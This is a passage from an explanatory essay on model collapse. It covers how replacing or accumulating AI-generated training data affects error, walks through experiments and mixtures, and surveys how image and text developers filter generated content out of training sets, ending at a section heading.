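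Accumulating data prevents this, because the four photographs stay in the training set. The share of pictures showing the blind judge may rise or fall as generated pictures are added, but it can't reach zero.

### The arithmetic of a single average

The difference between replacement and accumulation is easiest to follow when the "model" is a single number. Suppose a developer estimates the average of some quantity by averaging *n* real measurements, which vary around the true average with variance *s*². The expected squared error of the estimate is *s*²/*n*.

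The estimate is then used to generate *n* new measurements, which have the same variance *s*² but are centered on the estimate instead of the truth. Their average differs from the estimate by a new random error, whose expected square is again *s*²/*n*.

Under replacement, the developer discards the old measurements and uses the average of the new ones. Each round adds another independent error of the same size, so after *t* rounds, counting the real one as the first, the expected squared error is

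*t* × *s*²/*n*.

Under accumulation, the developer averages everything collected so far. At round *t* the newest batch is only one part in *t* of the pool, and the rest of the pool already averages out to the previous estimate. The new error therefore moves the estimate by only 1/*t* of its size, and its expected square shrinks by 1/*t*². Adding up the rounds gives

(*s*²/*n*) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/*t*²).

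The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, which is about 1.645. With *s*² = 1 and *n* = 100:

| Round | Replacement | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 0.010 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.0146 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.0155 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.0163 |

Accumulation looks good in this table because of what it is compared with, as *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) points out. A developer who ignored the generated measurements and kept using the first hundred real ones would have a constant error of 0.0100. Accumulation ends up at 0.0164, which is as bad as throwing away about 39 of the hundred real measurements. The generated data added only noise to what the developer already had. This conclusion doesn't depend on *Strong Model Collapse*, since it holds even in the most favourable case, where the generator is unbiased. *Recursive Learning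 Without Collapse* (2025) attributes to Kazdan and colleagues the similar finding that accumulating too much generated data leaves the last model worse than one trained only on real data.

For a training set, *n* is best read as the number of real examples of a particular subject. If a library has ten million photographs of handshakes, ten rounds of outright replacement would add an error of about one part in a million, too small to notice. If it has a hundred photographs of bobbin lace, the figures in the table apply.

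### Accumulation in real models

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested three kinds of model over successive rounds of training on generated data. Its language models had between 9 million and 125 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each round, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The error on held-out stories rose each round for every size of model when the new collection replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added.

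An accumulated set is larger than a replaced one, so size alone might have explained the gap. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the purely generated set grow to the same size. The models still got worse, though more slowly. In the previous example, this arrangement gives an error that grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, slowly but without limit.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories, so the "real" data that the chain kept in this experiment were themselves generated. The experiment is still a valid test of whether a chain drifts away from its starting point, but it can't show how a chain treats the odd, rare material in human writing, because stories that two chatbots wrote for kindergarteners contain little of it.

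The results for images were less reassuring. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a simple type of image model, a variational autoencoder, on CelebA, a set of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Replacing the real photographs with generated ones reduced the output to more or less a single face. Accumulating both worked much better, but the error still rose slowly, and although the models continued to draw both men and women, they stopped drawing glasses and accessories. The photographs of people in glasses were in the training set throughout, so keeping real data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model with limited capacity will go on learning a rare feature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention, but don't explain, a contradictory result by Martínez and colleagues, who used a different model on a much smaller set and saw it deteriorate quickly even with accumulation.

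The accompanying proof covers linear models, which are closely related to the single average above. Barzilai and Shamir extended the question to a wide class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. According to Wang and colleagues, they found that accumulation lets the models approach the truth if the initial sample of real data is allowed to grow. Amin and colleagues also note that the main result needs sample sizes that increase with the number of rounds. The single average shows why, since its error levels off at 0.0164 with a hundred real measurements, however many rounds follow, and at 0.000164 with ten thousand. On this account, accumulation is safe when the initial sample of real data is large compared with the number of rounds. General photographs of offices easily meet that condition, but many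 craft subjects don't.

### A gap that more data can't close

The discussion so far has assumed an unbiased generator, with errors that come from random sampling. The proof by Dohmatob and colleagues concerns generated data that keep differing systematically from real data. Because of that difference, even a small share of generated data can stop larger training sets from helping.

The Bloomberg analysis of pictures of judges makes a convenient example, with women at 34% in reality and 3% in Stable Diffusion's output. Suppose that real photographs match the 34%, and that a developer collects pictures of judges of which 48% are generated, the overall share on Adobe Stock. The proportion of women in the training set is then

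0.52 × 34% + 0.48 × 3% ≈ 19%.

The result is about 19% with either ten thousand or ten billion pictures, because more data makes the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the true value. At a generated share of 10%, the result is about 31%, which is closer, but more data doesn't correct the remaining error.

The share of women in later collections depends on which generator sellers use. If they keep using the old one, the share stays at 19%. If they switch to a new generator that has learned from the mixed set and reproduces its proportions, the share rises to about 27% in the next collection, then 31%, then 32%. The gap between the collection and the real photographs roughly halves each time, because real photographs make up about half of each new collection. *Strong Model Collapse* and the more hopeful proof by Wang and colleagues differ in which of these two cases they assume.

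The hopeful path requires a generator that reproduces what it was trained on. The Bloomberg figures suggest that early generators exaggerated instead, since women very likely made up more than 3% of the judges in their training pictures. If a generator exaggerated again at every round, the gap would remain even if sellers always used the latest version. Researchers could measure whether current generators still exaggerate, and for which subjects, without running a chain.

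### What people mean by "collapse"

Applying several of the eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found to the accumulating chain above shows how much turns on the choice.

| Collapse means that | Used by | Does the accumulating chain collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| The error grows without limit | Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in their proof | No, it stays below 0.0165 |
| The expected error rises from model to model | Alemohammad and colleagues | Yes, by smaller and smaller steps |
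| Extra data stop reducing the error | Dohmatob and colleagues | Yes, if all the extra data are generated |
| Rare items disappear | Shumailov and colleagues, for early collapse | Not from the training set, though perhaps from the output |

*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) calls a decline "mitigated" if quality levels off below that of the first model, and prevented only if later models are no worse than the first. By that standard, keeping a fixed set of real data mitigates the decline, and adding new real data can prevent it. The paper also proposes a training method that prevented the decline with a fixed set of real data in the paper's tests.

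The definition based on unlimited error is the least useful to someone buying pictures for a training set, because no developer would release a model whose error kept growing without limit.

### Real data in every round

A marketplace keeps receiving photographs as well as generated pictures, so the relevant chain has some of each in every batch. Amin and colleagues, who work at Google, solved the single-average problem for this case exactly. If *g* is the generated share of each batch after the first, and the developer can't tell which items are which, the expected squared error *V* at round *t* follows from the one before:

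*V*(*t*) = ((*t* − 1 + *g*)/*t*)² × *V*(*t* − 1) + (*s*²/*n*)/*t*².

The middle column below shows the results of running this for ten rounds with *s*² = 1 and *n* = 100. The last column shows what a developer with a perfect filter would get from the real measurements alone.

| Generated share of each new batch | Error after 10 rounds, all data | Error after 10 rounds, real data only |
|---|---|---|
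| 0% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 50% | 0.0033 | 0.0018 |
| 90% | 0.0112 | 0.0053 |
| 100% | 0.0155 | 0.0100 |

When half the new data is generated, the estimate's error falls to a third of its original value, although a perfect filter would cut it nearly in half again. When 90% is generated, the error is still above its starting value of 0.0100 after ten rounds and doesn't fall below it until round 24. Because the chain eventually improves, it would count as a success under a theorem about long-run behavior.

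When less than half of the data is generated, the error falls about as fast as it would with real data, apart from a constant factor. Above one half, it falls more and more slowly. Amin and colleagues found a harsher version of this threshold for classification, or learning which label belongs to which item, than for estimating averages. Suppose a rare type of lace turns up about once per batch on average. There is a fair chance that the first batch doesn't include it, and the model then has to guess its label. If it guesses wrong, it mislabels later examples, which go into the pool with the real ones. Ordinary training takes the majority label, so the model recovers only if correct labels from people eventually outnumber its own wrong ones.

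The lead of generated labels over real ones is a random walk that goes up by one with each generated label and down by one with each real label. If the counts start equal and 60% of new labels are generated, there is a 20% chance that generated labels take the lead immediately and the counts are never equal again. If fewer than 50% are generated, any lead they gain eventually disappears. So with enough contamination, a model can stay wrong about a rare item indefinitely, even though correct examples of it keep arriving.

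Amin and colleagues also built algorithms that avoid this problem at any share of generated data short of 100%. The faster one compares each label with the one the previous model would have produced. If they differ, the label must have come from a person, and the learner can trust it. This works because the developer knows which model produced the generated labels and can run it. A company that buys a picture library full of output from a dozen competitors' generators can't do this.

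The most general result is the proof by Wang and colleagues that chains of this kind approach the truth. They show that after *t* rounds the distance between the model and the truth shrinks at least as fast as

*t*^(−min(*p*, *r*, *q*)),

ignoring a logarithm in borderline cases. The smallest of the three exponents sets the pace:

- *p* is the speed at which the model would learn from real data alone. If it is the smallest, contamination costs nothing in speed, and the chain is limited by the model.
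- *r* is the real share of each batch. If it is the smallest, the chain is limited by data.
- *q* is the speed at which any bias in the real data fades, as when a stock library gradually corrects its pictures of judges. If it is the smallest, the chain is limited by bias.

For a simple average, *p* is one half, so the share of real data starts to matter when it drops below one half. Amin and colleagues found the same threshold by a different method, and the two results also agree on the speed beyond it.

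The model converges to the truth, but it can do so very slowly when little of the training data is real. When 50% of the data is real, halving the model's distance from the truth requires four times as many training rounds. At 25% it requires sixteen times as many, and at 10% about a thousand times as many. Developers don't train models for a thousand generations. The proof rules out models degenerating into nonsense, but a chain of models trained on heavily contaminated data may still barely improve.

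Wang and colleagues backed the theorem with three sets of tests. In simulations with 50 real data points per round and 2,000 rounds, the measured speeds broadly matched the predicted ones. A diffusion model trained to draw digits, using 300 images a round for 300 rounds, kept improving when well under half of the images were real, but collapsed when none were. They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text for 50 rounds. Its output lost almost all variety with no real text, but only 10% real text was enough to keep the output varied and perplexity on unseen articles falling.

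The image and language model tests differ from the theorem in one way that favours the chain. Wang and colleagues continued training the same model on each new batch instead of retraining on accumulated data. Every real item was new to the model, so it kept receiving new articles even when only 10% of the data was real. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover training by likelihood or cross-entropy, which is how developers train language models. The language result is therefore encouraging, but it isn't an instance of the theorem.

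### Tests with mixtures

Other experiments have varied the share of generated data directly. In his paper on contamination as an epidemic, Xiangyu Wang fine-tuned GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters, on 2,000 text samples a round. Each round, he started with a fresh copy of GPT-2 and mixed new real samples with output from the previous round's model. The table shows how much higher perplexity was than in a chain of models trained only on real text, where it stayed at about 33.5.

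| Generated share | Rise after 1 round | Rise after 7 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 |

The bottom row shows model collapse, in which the damage compounds from round to round. When 25%, 50% or 75% of the data was generated, most of the eventual damage was already there after one round. The next six rounds added little, although the statistical test still favoured slow growth over a plateau. So as long as at least a quarter of the data was real, the harm in this experiment came mainly from learning from some inferior data once, with little compounding. Part of the harm must also reflect the experiment's design, which replaced real samples with generated ones, whereas generated goods in a marketplace are mostly added to the real ones.

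The same pattern appeared with Shakespeare's text, but the damage was greater, with a rise of 4.0 at a 50% share and 187 at 100%. Wang suggests that this is because Shakespeare's language is less repetitive than an encyclopaedia's and so has more variety to lose.

In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), He, Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned models on medical records, then trained each successor only on its predecessor's output, starting each time from the original model. Over four rounds, the vocabulary of generated radiology reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200. Masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from a sample of the reports, while pneumonia and other common diagnoses remained. Among patients shown in generated chest X-rays, the share of men rose from 53% to 70%.

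One model was trained to write medical reports on real X-rays paired with generated reports. Over successive rounds of training, the share of its reports that declared "no acute findings" when there was a serious one rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. Using real images didn't protect the model from the errors in the generated text, which is discouraging for craft listings, where a photograph of a real mug may come with a description written by a chatbot.

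The mixtures are closer to the situation of a developer who keeps some real data. After four rounds, GPT-2 models trained on 5,000 radiology reports a round had these perplexities on real reports, compared with about 5.4 for the first model:

| Real share | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.19 |
| 50% | 6.81 |
| 75% | 6.21 |

Making a quarter of the training data real repaired nearly all the damage by this table's measure, but it did not restore the models' vocabulary. Reports from the 25% models used 43 different words, fewer than the 62 in reports from models trained with no real data. A model can become good at recognising varied reports and still write monotonous ones, and only the monotony matters to whoever trains on its output next. The perplexities also vary widely (211.5 plus or minus 209 in the top row), so small differences between them mean little.

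He and colleagues tested whether more generated text would help by enlarging the generated set to 25,000 reports by the last round. Perplexity was still higher, at 346.6, though the results varied so much that the safest reading is that five times as much generated text didn't help. In another test, the vocabulary of an eight-billion-parameter model trained on eye-clinic notes grew from 11,195 words to 37,456. Most of the added words had nothing to do with eyes, but a researcher who measured variety by counting words would have recorded an improvement.

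All of these studies use replacement chains or fixed mixtures on fairly small collections. They are good evidence of which problems appear first, but much weaker evidence of how severe those problems would become in a model trained on billions of pictures, most of them real.

### How a marketplace differs from the experiments

Some of the assumptions behind the hopeful results hold for marketplaces. Developers keep old collections, so they are closer to accumulating data than replacing it. New photographs still arrive on Adobe Stock and new human-written novels on Amazon, so each round includes real data as long as people keep supplying it. Image generators have gone through only a handful of versions since sellers began uploading their output in 2022, so results for one or two rounds are more relevant than those for nine or fifty. Wang and colleagues describe a two-round experiment by Hataya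 and colleagues in which a model trained on a mixture of real and generated data was worse than its predecessor.

Other assumptions fail, and the failures don't all point the same way.

**Many generators.** Nearly every experiment follows a single line of models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes how little work exists on the long-term effects of several models learning from one another. In one of the few tests, Xiangyu Wang kept the amount of generated text the same but had one, three or five models write it. With no real data, using three or five models instead of one reduced the damage from 87.6 points of perplexity to 85.6, an effect at the edge of statistical significance. With half the data real, the number of models made no difference. But all his models were versions of GPT-2 and tended to make the same mistakes. Image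 generators such as Midjourney and Firefly differ more from each other, so some of their errors could cancel out. They also learned from many of the same web pictures, though, and errors they share won't cancel.

**Selection by sellers.** Wang and colleagues' proof uses random draws of model output, but they acknowledge that real output is first selected, edited and published, which could amplify or reduce the damage. Experiments support both possibilities. In the digit experiments, favouring good-looking output preserved quality but destroyed variety. In a simulation of chains with fresh real data, Alemohammad and colleagues found that a modest amount of generated data can improve a model, because it passes on information from real data in earlier batches. They also found that selecting for typical output reduces the amount of generated data a developer can add before it does harm. But He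 and colleagues got better results by selecting generated reports close to real ones while also favouring unusual real reports. With a 25% share of real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 words to 93.

What counts is therefore the rule by which people select, and sellers don't select for pictures that a training set is short of.

**Partly generated goods.** The experiments divide data into real and generated, but some goods are a mix, such as a novel with two chapters written by a chatbot or a photograph with a generated dog added. Wang and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover such hybrids. Hybrids are probably less harmful as training data than wholly generated goods, because a person who rewrites a model's draft adds information the model lacked. I know of no experiment that has tested this by training successive models on hybrids.

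Generated goods cluster in some subjects, so the thresholds apply to the generated share within each subject, not to the average across subjects. A subject with few real examples and many generated ones fares worst under every result above.

The random errors that drive the replacement chains shrink as the number of examples grows. The largest language models learn from training sets millions of times larger than wikitext2, and at that size random errors matter only for rare items. A systematic gap between generated and real goods doesn't shrink with size, so the argument of Dohmatob and colleagues is the serious one for a large developer. That argument rests on a premise about the goods that no chain experiment has examined.

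### An experiment with marketplace goods

A direct test would use the goods themselves. Adobe is best placed to run it, because it holds declared generated images and photographs uploaded before it accepted generated ones. Starting from 10 million of those older photographs, it could train a medium-sized image generator on each of four sets:

| Set | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| The photographs alone | The baseline |
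| The photographs plus 5 million declared generated images | The effect of marketplace goods |
| The photographs plus 5 million unselected images, made by the same generators from the same captions | The effect of sellers' selection |
| The photographs plus 5 million newer photographs | What the same amount of real data would have added |

Testing should use photographs that none of the models was trained on, grouped by how many real examples of the subject the training set contained. An average over all subjects would hide the result for bobbin lace. For each group, researchers would measure accuracy and variety separately, since the medical experiments showed that one can recover without the other.

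Then they should repeat everything with 20 million and 40 million photographs, doubling and quadrupling the additions to match. If the harm from including generated images shrinks as the sets grow, the accumulation view is right about marketplaces. If it stays the same, generated goods differ from photographs in a way that more data can't fix, and *Strong Model Collapse* applies. Four sets at three sizes, with three runs each to allow for chance, come to 36 training runs.

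A second round of training would cost more, but further rounds might not be needed. Researchers could give the new models to stock image sellers, pay them to generate and choose pictures as they normally would, and train again on the results. In Xiangyu Wang's mixtures, the first round caused most of the damage. If a second round with real sellers added little more, developers could stop worrying about endless rounds of retraining and concentrate on the quality of this year's generated goods.

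## How developers keep generated goods out of training sets

Most developers of image models who describe their data say they remove generated images before *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from the whole dataset. They rarely report how many images they removed or what difference it made.

### Developers who filter

Google removed unsafe, violent and low-quality images from the training data for *Imagen 3* (2024), then removed AI-generated images so that the model wouldn't learn their artifacts and biases. The paper describes the data in two paragraphs, without explaining how the filter for generated images worked or giving the number of images it removed.

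Alibaba's Qwen team excluded images made by other AI models from its training data because they can introduce visual flaws, distorted lettering, biases and invented details, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). About 5% of the data is synthetic in a different way. A program drew known words onto images to teach the model to render text.

Tencent's team kept less than 45% of its more than 10 billion raw images, according to the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025). That figure covers every filter, including those for broken files, watermarks, collages and poor lighting, so it doesn't show how many images were generated. To remove generated images, the team ran a detector on each image and also dropped every image from any source with a high proportion of generated ones (*source-level removal*). The team didn't publish its cutoff. *Visual Generation in the New Era*,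 a survey by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), explains that developers remove whole sources because a detector working image by image misses too many generated images in a heavily contaminated source.

The most specific claim of damage comes from the Chinese company Meituan, which trained an image generator on 1.2 billion images. Its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) states that even a small fraction of generated images in the training data gives the model's output a "plastic" or "greasy" texture. The model seems to learn faster at first, but it settles too early on a narrow range of results, and later training can't make its images as realistic as they might have been.

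Meituan's team therefore built its own detector and used it to remove generated images from the collection. In the last stage of training, it also used a detector as one of several programs that scored the model's output. The model learned to raise its scores, which meant producing images that the detector classified as real. If other developers do the same, future generated goods will be harder to filter out, because sellers will be using tools trained against detectors. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

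In June 2026, Wu and colleagues described such filters as a central part of image pipelines and named three more models whose developers use them. For one of these, *Wan-Image* (2026), people also inspect random samples after the automatic filters run.

The most relevant filter for marketplaces is another one from Alibaba, because some of its source images came from e-commerce sites. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities*, reduced billions of images to 440 million. They removed images as AI-generated only if their classifier marked them as such with high confidence. This keeps human-made images that merely look artificial, such as a retouched photograph of a perfume bottle, but it also keeps generated images that the classifier marked with less confidence.

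MOSI.AI, a Chinese company working with two universities, cut about 5 billion images to 3 billion by removing duplicates and generated images, according to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026). The report doesn't give separate counts for the two. One of its image sources, ReLAION, shrank from 1.95 billion records to 1.19 billion. ReLAION is a cleaned-up release of a collection that LAION published in 2022, so hardly any of its images can be generated, unless websites have since replaced the originals. The 760 million removed records must therefore be mostly duplicates, perhaps with some human-made images that the detector wrongly flagged. MOSI.AI could have used this source to estimate its detector's false positive rate.

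### Developers who keep generated images

Microsoft's team built the pre-training set for its image generator, Lens, from four kinds of source, one of which it calls "public synthetic data". *Lens* (2026) lists nine cleaning steps, including ones for watermarks, blur and near-duplicates, but none for generated images. It doesn't list the public datasets the team used. The model has 3.8 billion parameters and matched or beat several larger models on standard tests, so deliberately including some generated images evidently doesn't ruin a model. However, the team didn't train a version without generated images, and it added a later stage of training partly to suppress artifacts, so it is unclear whether the generated images caused any of those artifacts.

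Other developers describe their filters without mentioning generated images. *WeLM-Image* (2026) reports cutting about 5 billion images to 0.6 billion with programs that check resolution, blur, duplicates and safety. *LLaDA-Image* (2026) describes filtering images by size, appearance and technical quality. A clean, sharp, well-composed generated image would pass all these checks, and might pass them more easily than a photograph.

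### Findings and assertions

Researchers test whether a filter helps by running an *ablation*, training the same model with and without the filter and comparing the results. Several of these teams published ablations of other components, but not of their filters.

| Report | Treatment of generated images | Support offered for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Imagen 3* | Removed | Reason stated |
| *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Left out | Reasons stated |
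| *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | Detector and source-level removal | Harm to training stated |
| *LongCat-Image Technical Report* | Removed from the collected images | The team's own experiments, cited without figures |
| Wang and colleagues at Alibaba | High-confidence cases removed | Reason stated |
| *MOSS-Image Technical Report* | Removed | Ablation of other filters |
| *Lens* | Some kept on purpose | Ablation of captions |

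Meituan's claim deserves more weight than the others because it describes a particular symptom and refers to experiments. But "a small fraction" could mean 0.1% or 5%, and a reader can't judge how bad the texture was. Wu and colleagues treat the agreement among developers as informative, and it does show that experienced teams expect harm. It is weaker evidence of how large the harm is, since the teams read one another's reports and a detector requires few resources compared with training.

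MOSI.AI's ablation suggests that filtering training data for quality can make a model worse. The team trained one small model on 1.18 billion images from ReLAION and another on the 43% that passed extra checks for size, brightness, colour saturation, watermarks and a "natural" look. The filtered model did worse on three of four tests and about the same on the fourth. Its score for writing text in images was 0.12, against 0.52 for the unfiltered model, perhaps because the checks removed posters and packaging. The team trained each model only once, and it treats one of the four tests as a rough guide when the training sets differ. A detector that discards many human-made images could do similar harm, but the team kept its filter for generated images without testing it in this way.

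*Diff-Aid* (2026) reports the nearest published test of generated images, a fine-tuning experiment that trained a small add-on for an existing generator. One training set contained real images and selected output from two good generators. The other also included lower-quality output from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model. On a score that predicts human preferences, the generator got 10.84 with the first add-on, 10.74 with the second, and 10.42 with neither. The lower-quality images therefore did slight harm, if the gap isn't chance. Both sets contained generated images, so the test doesn't show the effect of removing all of them.

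### One catalogue, several filters

Suppose a developer has 100 images from a stock catalogue, half of them generated. A detector catches 90% of the generated images and wrongly drops 5% of the human-made ones:

- Of the 50 generated images, 5 remain.
- Of the 50 human-made images, 47.5 remain.

The developer keeps 52.5 images, of which 9.5% are generated. In general, if *g* is the generated share of a source, *t* the share of generated images that the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share left after filtering is

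*g* × (1 − *t*) / (*g* × (1 − *t*) + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *f*)).

Source-level removal cuts the generated share to zero but also discards all 50 human-made images. A licensee with access to sellers' declarations has a third choice. The table uses an invented figure of 95% for the share of generated images that sellers declare.

| Method | Generated images left | Human-made images left | Generated share |
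|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Detector | 5 | 47.5 | 9.5% |
| Declarations | 2.5 | 50 | 4.8% |
| Declarations, then detector | 0.25 | 47.5 | 0.5% |
| Source-level removal | 0 | 0 | None left |

On these figures, the box that sellers tick to disclose generated images is more useful than the detector, and it excludes no human-made images. The 0.5% is optimistic, though, because sellers who hide an image's origin may also choose images that detectors miss.

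The detector in the example, which catches 90% of generated images with 5% false positives, would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.98 if its scores for real and generated images follow two bell curves of equal width. The best retrained detector in the tests by Gushchin and colleagues reached that level on unprocessed files. On their most difficult images, detectors averaged 0.79 before processing and 0.60 after ordinary damage such as blurring and compression. With the same 5% false positives, those averages correspond to catching about 31% and 10% of generated images, which would leave the filtered catalogue 42% or 49% generated. A crawler that collects compressed previews is closer to the second case, which helps explain why a developer might give up on a source altogether.

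### Dropping the whole source

Tencent's unpublished cutoff amounts to a decision about how much generated material the team will tolerate after filtering. With the 90% detector, the formula gives the highest generated share that a source can have before filtering:

| Generated share tolerated after filtering | Highest share before filtering |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 51% |

Shutterstock, where Bauernschmitt counted 1.7% generated items, passes on any row. Adobe Stock, at 48%, passes only on the last.

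Deciding site by site is crude. A developer who licenses the files could instead remove them by contributor, subject or upload date. Filtering by date would work well for Adobe Stock, if Kneschke's counts are right. The number of images not declared as AI-generated hardly grew after May 2023, so a copy from that date would contain nearly as many of them as a later copy, and very few generated ones. It would, however, miss the events and fashions of the next two years. A crawler usually can't make such distinctions, because the page may not show the upload date.

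Some developers exclude stock sites entirely, even those with few generated images. For the open dataset *MONET* (2026), researchers removed every image whose web address contained the name of a known stock provider, including Shutterstock, Getty, Unsplash and Pexels. Some of these images had visible watermarks, but most of those from Unsplash and Pexels had none, which would have made them harder to filter out later. The rule also removes Getty's human-made photographs, and it misses stock images that have been copied to other websites, such as a judge's portrait on a law firm's site.

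When a developer removes a whole site because it is flooded with generated images, a photographer who sells there can disappear from the training set even if she labels all her work honestly. The developer may still find her pictures elsewhere, since photographers often offer the same picture through several agencies. Some photographers don't want developers to train on their work, so they lose nothing they value when a site is removed.

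Developers who avoid Adobe Stock have no reason to license its content, and contributors there depend on Adobe's own training bonus for income from AI training. A library that refuses generated uploads can offer developers the guarantee that Bria requires of its suppliers, so sellers have a reason to prefer it even if it pays less per sale.

Filters also treat some kinds of human work worse than others. The Qwen team removed images with unnaturally high colour saturation, which it regards as a frequent sign of artificial rendering, but bright lighting alone may push a photo of sweets or nail polish over the limit. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba reduce the number of white-background pictures, which are common in shops and stock libraries, so that they don't dominate the set. Meituan's team first limited illustrations, cartoons and similar art to about 0.5% of its pre-training data, because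 too much of it early on made the model's photorealistic images worse, and later raised the share to 2.5%. Illustrations from Etsy can therefore make up only a very small part of such a collection, whether people or AI made them.

### Text

Developers of language models can filter by date more strictly than image buyers can, because a crawl that Common Crawl stored in 2021 can't contain text from 2023, whatever date a page displays. But developers who use only older crawls lose everything written since.

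Detectors do much better on text than on images. Of the e-books released on Amazon in 2025, Reimers and Waldfogel's shares imply that 1.62 million had AI text and 1.45 million did not. The newest Pangram detector caught 96.7% of fully generated documents and made almost no mistakes on human ones. If a developer ran it on all these books with the same accuracy, about 53,000 generated books would remain, or 3.6% of those kept. The true figure would be higher, because many of these books are only partly generated and some authors use models that evade detectors. But the developer would keep nearly all the human-written books, and no image filter can reliably do the same for human-made images.

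Another method scores a whole collection at once instead of judging each document. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, measure three things:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequency of phrases falls off, since generated text tends to lack rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about which text is predictable, since they tend to agree more on generated text

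They combine the measurements into a vector *f*, and compare it with the average *μ* of text from before generators were common:

score = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

Here Σ describes how much the three measurements vary, and vary together, in the old text. The score is therefore a distance from ordinary human writing, adjusted for how much human writing normally varies. A developer can divide a collection into pieces, called shards, and discard those with the highest scores. For books, a shard might be one publisher's catalogue or the books published under one pen name, which would make this method a finer version of source-level removal.

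The method depends on where the developer sets the threshold. Myakala and colleagues first used a simple rule that should have flagged 5% of clean text, but it flagged 21% of the encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples, which are naturally repetitive kinds of writing. When they calibrated the threshold on separate clean text, the rate was between 4% and 7% in every field, including news, where the simple rule had flagged nothing. Most of these samples came from templates, not real contracts or medical notes, so the improvement still needs to be confirmed.

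Myakala and colleagues ran a tiny test of whether removal helps, and the result went against their hypothesis. They planted eight invented facts in a collection of 37 shards that was 70% generated, removed the highest-scoring shards in steps, and fine-tuned a small model on the rest. With nothing removed, the model recalled all eight facts in one version of the test and seven in the other. Removing generated shards did not improve recall. Once three quarters of the shards were gone, recall fell to six and five, because the researchers had started to delete the documents containing the facts. They blame the test's design, in which the model saw each fact often enough to memorise it regardless of the surrounding generated text. The result shows that excessive filtering can remove facts the model would otherwise learn, but it doesn't show that contamination is harmless.

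The method is also slow currently. On one processor core, scoring a billion tokens took at least 3,674 hours, nearly all of it spent running the three language models. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would take more than 6,000 years of processor time. Running the models only on doubtful shards cuts the time by about 62%. Graphics chips would cut it far more, though nobody has measured by how much.

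The remaining approach is to buy text whose origin someone can vouch for. The simplest case is a publisher's books from before 2023. For newer books, the developer relies on the author's word or on evidence such as drafts, just as Bria relies on its image suppliers.

### Why developers add generated data and remove it too

The teams that remove generated images from their web data also add generated captions. Google paired its images with captions written by several Gemini models. When an image had both generated and non-generated captions, MOSS-Image's developers used a generated one four times in five. The captions used to train Lens were all written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and averaged about 109 words.

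Microsoft's team trained three identical small models on 130 million images, one with brief generated captions, one with detailed ones, and one with an equal mixture. The model with detailed captions did best on GenEval, a test of whether images match requests about objects, colours and positions. All three sets of captions were generated, so the comparison shows the value of detail, not of machine writing. The Qwen team kept some original captions from websites because they include names of plants and cartoon characters that its captioning model doesn't always recognise.

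A caption made this way starts from a real photograph, so a developer can check the words against it. For LLaDA-Image, two models wrote the captions, and one of them compared each caption with its image and discarded those that mentioned absent objects or misread visible text. The same check would probably not catch the crocheted raccoon from the Etsy example, because its picture matches its caption even though no such toy exists.

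Text drawn by a program is safer still, because developers know exactly which letters each image contains. Meituan's team made more than 10 million such images, mainly to teach rare Chinese characters. The team showed the model more examples of the characters it got wrong and fewer of those it had learned. They stopped using these images before the end of pre-training because their plain backgrounds were making the model's pictures less natural.

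Developers can also arrange generated data so that the model never learns to imitate the generated part. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba use a program to erase an object from a real photograph, then train the model to turn the altered image back into the original. A model learning to add a cup to a table therefore learns from a real cup. Where this method doesn't work, they generate candidates with specialised models and filter the results, partly by how artificial they look.

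Developers vary widely in how much generated material they reject. According to Wu and colleagues, one team generated 20 million candidates for an editing dataset and kept 1 million, while another team kept 6 million of 8 million images. Marketplace sellers also reject images, but they select for buyers rather than for what a model needs. Developers also know which model made each example, what request produced it, and how often it will appear in training.

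The same reasoning applies to exercises for language models. A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem or run a piece of generated code. Myakala and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on generated data regained the usual benefits of more data when the generated data could be verified. Developers have no answer key for a travel guide to Lisbon sold on Amazon, and checking the opening hours it lists would cost more than the book is worth to them.

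Meituan's team excluded generated images from its training data unless it had chosen them itself. It described its early and middle training as free of generated images, yet in the middle stage it added a small share made by models that it had trained on rare subjects and styles. It also added generated images to the fine-tuning set after people had checked each one for distortions and flaws.

### How clean is clean enough

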